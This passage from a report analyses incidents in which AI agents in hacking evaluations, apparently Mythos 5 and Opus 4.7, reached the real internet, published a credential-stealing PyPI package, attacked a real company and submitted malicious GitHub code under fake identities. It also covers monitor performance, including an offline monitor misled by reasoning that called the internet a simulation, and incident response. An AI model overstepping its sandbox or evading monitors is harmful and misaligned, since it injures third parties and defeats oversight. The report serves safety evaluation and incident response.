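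Both models thus responded more reliably to a statement about what they were allowed to do than to indirect evidence about what was real. This is convenient for evaluators, who decide the scope and can state it truthfully whatever the condition of the network. The comparison is loose, though, because Anthropic used different edits on the two records, measured different actions, and didn't show Mythos 5 a banner like the one that deterred Opus 4.7.

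### How much weight the experiments can bear

Some of the misbehaviour in a re-run may occur because the record contains dozens or hundreds of earlier steps that point towards an attack, and the model simply continues them. The edits and made-up command results are also imperfect copies of the original environment, and a model already looking for signs of a simulation might detect the differences.

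The rates are also uncertain because Anthropic couldn't check all the graders' judgements by hand. At action 67, one experiment found Mythos 5 acting outside the sandbox in about 45% of unedited continuations. Another found the model proceeding with its plan in about 77%, even though that experiment followed it for one turn instead of five, so the two must have counted different things. Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions, such as 90% against 40%, than in any single rate.

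All of this comes from three incidents, and other models behave differently when they continue the same records. At action 67 of the PyPI run, Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed in every re-run and Claude Mythos 5.1 declined in about 85%, compared with 23% for Mythos 5. But at a decision point in the research model's record, Opus 5 almost never declined. A team testing a new model can't assume that it will follow a scope statement as well as the previous model did, even if both came from the same company.

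### What instructions can be relied on for

Clear wording helps most with honest misunderstandings. Opus 4.7 acted on a false belief about what it was permitted to do, and one sentence from the operator corrected it. Tasks that can be completed, names that nobody else owns, and a command the model can use to give up remove other reasons to go outside the task's limits. Evaluators who leave these out risk incidents that a more careful prompt would probably have prevented.

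A stated limit also makes the results easier to interpret. If an agent publishes outside the test environment after the prompt forbade it, the evaluator knows that the model broke an explicit rule. When the prompt doesn't mention outside systems, people can argue over whether an agent that attacked one was disobedient or confused, as they did after the July incidents. Whoever monitors the run can also judge the agent's actions against the written limits.

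Instructions can't replace a closed network. Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 runs, 20 agents reach the point of publishing a package to a public registry. If a reminder stops 90% of them, two still publish. If the reminder is a few turns old and stops 40%, 12 publish. If there is no route to the registry, none can publish, however the evaluator worded the prompt.

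## Monitoring runs and responding to a release

Claude models had been reaching the internet from Irregular's test environments since at least January 2026, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until July. Evaluators therefore need a way to detect a faulty environment while a test is running. If an agent has already published something, they also have to limit the damage, which requires help from people who don't know that a test was taking place.

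### What a monitor can watch

A monitor can read the agent's reasoning, check its actions or watch its network traffic. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to do all three continuously.

A model's reasoning usually gives the earliest warning. More than 1,300 actions before Mythos 5 succeeded in publishing a malicious package, and before it had harmed anyone, it wrote down its plan to do so. But a monitor can read only what the model writes, and Mythos 5 mostly wrote that the internet was a simulation.

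An agent's actions, meaning its commands and other tool calls, show what it does regardless of what it says about its surroundings. In an offensive test, though, most actions look like an attack because the task calls for one. A monitor needs the test's scope to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones, so Anthropic tells evaluators to supply it. In the PyPI run, evaluators would have had no scope to supply because the prompt set no limits.

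Network traffic is the easiest signal to judge when the environment is supposed to be sealed. Any successful connection to an outside address other than the model's API means something has gone wrong, so a simple rule can end the run without interpreting the model's reasoning. Such a rule would have stopped Mythos 5 at about action 30. The rule has to cover every machine the agent might take over, because Mythos 5 got out with credentials it found during the task.

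If the test permits internet access, network traffic is much less informative. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a monitor may show that an agent contacted GitHub but not whether it downloaded a tool or submitted malicious code.

### Blocking an action or reading about it later

According to a timestamp Hakan found in PyPI's change log, the agent's project was created at 11:27 UTC on Saturday 18 July, which was 4:27 a.m. in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters. PyPI quarantined the project within 18 minutes. An upload takes seconds. Even if an alarm had woken an engineer the moment this one finished, scanners would probably have been installing the package before the engineer understood the problem. Only an automatic block before the upload could have protected every scanner.

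| When the evaluator intervenes | What this could still have prevented in the PyPI run |
|---|---|
| Before the upload runs | Every installation and everything that followed |
| Minutes after the upload | The attack on the security company's database, and work on a second package |
| When someone reads the transcript later | Further misuse of the stolen credentials, and similar failures in other runs |

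Even someone reading the transcript once an hour could have prevented this upload, because PyPI's sign-up process delayed the agent for most of the run. But an agent that found a working upload token could publish a package almost immediately after planning to.

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can show how a model usually behaves, but it is a poor way to find rare events, since a team that reviews 10% of its transcripts has a 90% chance of missing any particular bad run.

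Anthropic has since added a live classifier, a program that checks each action before it runs. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Anthropic's tests of its monitors

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents and found that its new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. This is encouraging, but Anthropic built these monitors after the incidents, knowing what they had to catch. Its assessment also doesn't include a catch rate or false alarm rate.

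False alarms are costly when each one ends a run. Suppose a harmless run has 1,000 actions and the evaluator is willing to lose about 5% of such runs. The monitor can then wrongly flag only about one action in 20,000:

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Testers will be tempted to switch off a monitor that does much worse.

Anthropic also tested three monitors that it had not designed for cyber evaluations. The first was the cyber safeguards on its released models. The second was auto mode, a feature of its coding tool Claude Code that checks an agent's proposed actions and refuses those that look dangerous. The third was an offline monitor, in which a Claude model reads records afterward, mainly to look for sabotage.

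| Monitor | Mythos 5 (PyPI package) | Opus 4.7 (real company) | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto mode | Would have refused 66% of actions | Would have refused 55% of actions | Would have refused 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, with reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident after the model wrote about the harm |
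| Offline monitor, without reasoning | Flagged about 50% of actions | No figure published | Flagged nothing |

The cyber safeguards would have stopped all three incidents, but they would also have stopped the tests, so they aren't suitable for supervising hacking tests. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. Even when Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the safeguards flagged more than 40% of turns in each record, many of them before the model had reached the internet.

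Anthropic judged that auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents. It mostly failed on the research model's run, possibly because that run looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode has instructions to allow.

Auto mode lets the agent continue after a refusal. In a limited number of re-runs, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after being refused. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again. Anthropic saw it make only simple changes and thinks auto mode would eventually have stopped it. But an evaluator has little reason to allow the extra attempts, and ending the run at the first clear breach is safer.

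The offline monitor's failure on the PyPI run is more worrying. It flagged about 19 of the 1,881 actions, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5's reasoning described the environment as simulated, so the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about half the actions.

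Monitors should still read a model's reasoning as well as its commands and results. In the research model's case, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it.

An evaluator could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and act on an alarm from either run. This would have caught all three incidents, according to Anthropic's results, but it would take more computing and raise more false alarms. Anthropic intends to make the offline monitor more robust. In the meantime, it has added another monitor to its internal systems with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

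### How AISI noticed its incident

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code change it had submitted on GitHub. AISI then stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

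The response was fast, but detection had taken three days and depended partly on luck, because Tor traffic is unusual enough to stand out. An agent that used only ordinary web connections might have continued for longer. AISI is now adding monitors that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during an evaluation.

AISI was right to end every run. Agents had been reusing accounts and files that another agent left behind, so stopping only the run that set off the alert could have let others continue the same activity. OpenAI staff, by contrast, investigated an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the evaluation continue.

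### Searching old runs

Anthropic began searching its old evaluations on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, according to its July report. The search covered 141,006 runs, but these did not include the fourth incident. To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the transcripts, and the agent missed some from open environments. Reading the 141,006 runs more carefully would therefore not have uncovered the fourth incident.

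The later search covered about 481 million transcripts and had two stages, as Anthropic describes. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for closer reading:

9.2 million ÷ 481 million ≈ 1.9%

The first stage removed 98% of the material, but the remaining 9.2 million transcripts were still too many for people to read. At one minute each, they would take about 153,000 hours, or roughly 77 years of full-time work. A minute is also far too short, since the published record of the PyPI run alone fills 1,022 pages. Claude's review of these transcripts found only the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, or about one in every 1.3 million transcripts.

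A search this large has to use a model to do the reading, and that model may make the same mistakes as the offline monitor. Anthropic's search found all four known incidents again, but this is only modest reassurance. A search that detects half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like.

In a separate check of its recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found models using misconfigured sandboxes, but none had compromised an outside system. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. AISI is also auditing its past evaluations.

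### What to do after an agent publishes something

The evaluator should first stop every run that shares the environment or the agent's accounts, without waiting for a full investigation. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it saw suspicious transcripts, a day before it identified the three incidents.

Next, the evaluator should preserve the records by isolating the test machines instead of deleting them, and by keeping the transcript, the network logs, every version of the package and any data it sent back. The returned data may be the only evidence of who ran the code. It may also contain strangers' passwords, so the evaluator should limit access to it.

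The evaluator should tell the registry as soon as someone has confirmed the upload. Useful details include the package name and versions, the account and email address, the upload times and any outside addresses the code contacts. Anthropic gave PyPI what it calls "the relevant indicators", even though PyPI had already removed the package. Such details can still help a registry find other uploads by the same agent.

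The registry or platform may also be able to contact people the evaluator can't. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with.

The evaluator then has to find and warn the people whose machines ran the package, who may not know that anything happened. On 27 July, Anthropic sent warnings to the three organisations affected by its first incidents. The two it reached had not detected the intrusions, and it was still trying to reach the third on 30 July. By 9 September, it had notified all affected parties, including the victim of the fourth incident.

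A warning should explain what the code took, so that recipients know which credentials to change. OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), the entry for `mlflow-ui` in a public database of malicious packages and software flaws, lists cloud credentials, registry tokens and database addresses among the package's targets. It also attributes the package to an Anthropic agent in a misconfigured test. Security tools that use the database can alert people who have never read Anthropic's report.

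Public disclosure can reach anyone the direct warnings missed if it includes enough detail. Anthropic's July report named neither the affected organisations nor the package. Withholding the victims' names is reasonable, but withholding the package's name is harder to justify, because people need it to check their own machines and it doesn't reveal who installed it. Anthropic may have seen little urgency, since it believed all 15 machines belonged to security companies. The connection to `mlflow-ui` became public only in September, after an outsider worked out the name and Hakan checked it.

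Keeping the victims anonymous can also cast suspicion on others. In *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026), the security company StepSecurity announced that it was not the company whose scanner had leaked credentials, and that Anthropic had confirmed this in writing.

### How long each response took

The table counts days from the first package or unsanctioned action in each case.

| Event | PyPI package | RubyGems packages | GitHub code change |
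|---|---|---|---|
| First package or action | 18 July | 5 May | 25 July |
| Registry or maintainer responded | Quarantine within 18 minutes | Sign-ups closed on 12 May (7 days) | Maintainer refused the code, date not published |
| Evaluator or developer found the incident | 24 July (6 days) | Date not published | 28 July (3 days) |
| Affected people or services told | Warnings sent on 27 July (9 days) | No warning from OpenAI reported | GitHub told before 4 August (within 10 days) |
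| Public learned that AI agents were responsible | 30 July (12 days) | 11 September (129 days) | 4 August (10 days) |

PyPI's systems quarantined the package six days before Anthropic knew there was a problem. However, quarantine couldn't revoke the stolen credentials, which remained in Anthropic's records throughout the nine days before it sent any warning.

RubyGems noticed the flood within days but didn't know where it came from, so it closed sign-ups to everyone. OpenAI could have stopped the agents directly if it had recognised what they were doing. Kitts and colleagues say that the flaw the agents tried to exploit was found and fixed independently of the incident. If OpenAI had reported the flaw in May, it could have been fixed more than two months earlier.

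The 129 days also differ in kind from the other disclosure times, because outside researchers, not the developer, made the connection public. The connection might have remained unknown if they hadn't searched old packages.

Anthropic and AISI both published within two weeks of the first harmful act. OpenAI disclosed a separate incident six days after Irregular told it that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website. These examples suggest that early disclosure is feasible, but early explanations may need correcting, as Anthropic's July account of the models' beliefs did. Anthropic says its wish to disclose quickly limited that analysis. An evaluator can avoid this by first publishing the facts that affected people need and explaining the model's motives later.

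### Legal duties and official inquiries

Neither Anthropic's July report nor AISI's August report cites a law requiring notice to the victims or the public. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The definition mainly covers death, injury, catastrophic risk and certain kinds of deception against the developer, so publishing the PyPI package probably doesn't qualify.

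Data-protection law could apply to a company if an agent copied its users' details. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation normally has 72 hours to report a breach of personal data after becoming aware of it. A company can't report a breach it doesn't know about, so a late warning from the evaluator also delays the official report.

A subcommittee of the US Senate's homeland security committee examined agent attacks more generally at a hearing called "Rogue AI" on 30 September, where METR's president gave evidence. His written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), covers the attack on Hugging Face, wider patterns in agent risks and ways to anticipate future incidents. A hearing can inform new rules, but it is not a technical investigation of a particular run.

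### METR's review of the Anthropic incidents

Outside reviewers can check whether an evaluator found all the relevant records and interpreted them fairly. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers all four of its incidents. According to Anthropic's September assessment, METR can see transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. The review helped even before it began, because Anthropic found the fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR.

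METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended in early November. The lack of a report doesn't necessarily mean that something went wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They would also look for causes in the models' training and assess whether the developer's planned remedies address them.

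METR also suggests narrower early investigations that establish basic facts. It published a report of this kind on OpenAI's agents on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. A similar early report on the PyPI package would have been useful, because the main public accounts of what Mythos 5 believed and how well Anthropic's monitors performed still come from Anthropic.

How much METR can publish depends on its terms with Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was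 free to say so and to share its main conclusions about risk. Neither review covered the incidents. Anthropic's September assessment describes METR's access for the incident review but not who may redact the results.

AISI also said in August that it intended to have METR review its incident and was still working out the scope. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's test severe, citing the fake identities the model used to submit malicious code. Anthropic's assessment became public in October, about three months after AISI stopped the runs.
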